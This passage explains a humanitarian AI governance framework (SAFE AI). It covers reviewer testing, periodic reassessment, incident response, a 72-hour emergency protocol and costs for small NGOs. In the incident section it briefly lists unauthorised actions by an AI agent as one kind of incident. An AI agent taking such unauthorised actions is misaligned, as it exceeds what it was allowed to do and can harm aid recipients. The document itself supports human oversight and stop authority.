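The most useful second reviewer is someone who catches the kinds of errors the first one misses. If nobody in the office catches wrong definitions, a one-page list of definitions or an hour with a sector specialist will help more than a third generalist.

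The test should include omissions too. A colleague can delete the only paragraph about displaced people who rent rooms, then see whether the local reviewer asks about them. If a reviewer does badly, the agency should first check whether it gave them enough time and documents. Punishing low scores would encourage reviewers to flag everything.

### Review after the system goes live

A model that passed its pilot can get worse when the supplier updates it, and a crisis can change until the model no longer suits it. SAFE AI sets these minimum intervals:

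| Review | Tier 1 | Tiers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People read a selection of generated output | Monthly | Monthly |
| Formal reassessment | Every six months | Every three months |
| Independent audit for bias | Not required | Yearly |
| Reassessment after a trigger | Immediately | Immediately |

For the monthly review, someone could compare ten randomly chosen outputs with their sources. The formal reassessment covers accuracy, safety, security, bias, privacy, explanations and accountability. It requires figures from before launch, since without them nobody can tell whether performance has fallen.

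Triggers include a new version of the model, a drop in accuracy, a new wave of displacement, the departure of someone with authority over the system, and signs that staff use the output for decisions it was never meant to inform. McElhinney and colleagues point out that frontline staff and affected people usually notice the social and humanitarian changes first, so a technical dashboard is not enough. Reports from these groups have to reach the person who can stop the system.

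Suppliers may update a commercial model often, and a small team can't run a full reassessment every time. The framework allows different responses to different triggers, as long as someone records a decision. After an update, staff could repeat the pilot's test and run a full reassessment only if the results get worse.

Each reassessment ends in one of five decisions: continue using the system, adjust how staff use it, require the supplier to fix it, pause it or shut it down. If people depend on the system for aid or information, the agency has to tell them about a pause or shutdown and offer an alternative.

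### When something goes wrong

SAFE AI defines incidents broadly to include any output that harms someone or is credibly suspected of doing so, and any wrong output that staff act on with real consequences for people. Incidents also include privacy breaches, unauthorised actions by an AI agent, and serious reports from communities or staff that people have been excluded. A false figure that a checker corrects before anyone uses it is not necessarily an incident, but the agency should still record it because a checker may miss the next one.

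In the invented example, district A received $110,000 too much because of a wrong figure, which would count as an incident. The officer who discovers it logs it at once, even if the cause is still unclear. The officer also tells the person with stop authority, within 24 hours for a tier 2 or 3 use and within 48 hours for a tier 1 use.

That person first protects people by stopping any payments that have not gone out, suspending the use of similar summaries, and arranging water for districts B and C. Once this is done, staff investigate whether the model misread the source, a person copied the number out of context, or both. Someone independent should take part if the harm is of medium severity or worse. The agency tells people in the affected districts what happened and what it has changed, writes a report, and decides whether the system can resume.

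McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies that record no incidents over a long period to question whether their staff can identify and report them.

### The first 72 hours of an emergency

After an earthquake, nobody has two weeks for an impact assessment. McElhinney and colleagues consider SAFE AI best suited to operations already under way, though agencies can also use it to prepare. An agency that has approved a tool, trained reviewers and written an incident procedure beforehand could use this shortened version:

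| Time | What staff do |
|---|---|
| First 6 hours | Name the person who can stop the model, and a deputy. Use it only to translate, sort and search documents and to draft short summaries. Send any report of violence, abuse or discrimination straight to a protection specialist. |
| 6 to 24 hours | Limit each summary to 20 claims. Trace every figure that affects where aid goes. Mark the other claims "unchecked", with the date and time. |
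| 24 to 48 hours | Phone people who know the area and ask which places and groups are missing. Correct the summary and tell everyone who received the earlier version. |
| 48 to 72 hours | Compare the summary with the first field reports. Decide whether to continue, restrict or stop using the model. |

Staff can postpone a second review, a check of minor claims, the planted-error test and most of the paperwork. They can't drop these five checks:

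- No personal data goes into an unapproved tool.
- A person traces every figure that decides where aid goes.
- A protection specialist reads every report of possible violence, abuse or discrimination.
- Someone who knows the area looks for missing people and places.
- A named person can stop the system at any hour.

During this period, no model should decide which households receive aid or lose it, because there is no time to test the ranking or hear appeals.

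Suppose five of the 20 claims affect where aid goes and each takes 20 minutes to trace. Tracing them takes 100 minutes, and an hour of phone calls and an hour of protection review bring the total to three hours and 40 minutes. If trucks have to leave sooner, staff can send a first load based on reports from colleagues in the area and leave the unchecked figure out of the decision.

An agency that has not prepared before an emergency should use the model only for tasks such as translating public reports, because an untested system is no safer in an emergency. SAFE AI requires an incident procedure before any tier 2 or 3 system goes live.

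### What a small organisation can afford

A local NGO may not be able to pay for all this. McElhinney and colleagues cite an estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough outside assessment of an AI system, and accept that most humanitarian organisations can't afford that alone. But the cost rises with the risk of the use, so an organisation can reduce it by choosing simpler uses.

A small organisation can limit its checking to the few documents that influence money or aid. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy guide claims that checking always takes less time than acting on a flawed finding would waste, but that is too strong for meeting notes, where most errors do little harm. Suppose the organisation writes two summaries a month that need checking, with 20 claims each. At three minutes per claim, checking takes two hours. Tracing the three most important figures in each summary, at 20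 minutes per figure, takes another two hours, and the monthly review and log take two more. If the model saves less than six hours a month, the organisation should stop using it for this work.

For tier 2 uses, McElhinney and colleagues suggest combining the supplier's test results with the organisation's own sample checks and a review by another agency or a university. Two neighbouring NGOs could check each other's drafts and plant errors for each other to find, provided they share no personal data. A UN agency or donor that wants AI-assisted reports from a local partner should pay for the checking as part of the grant.

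An organisation that can't pay for independent review, visits to excluded families and appeals should not use a model to rank households for aid, however much time the model would save.

Small organisations have one advantage in that their staff often live in the area, speak its languages and know which families never appear on a list. A large agency has to find and pay for this knowledge.
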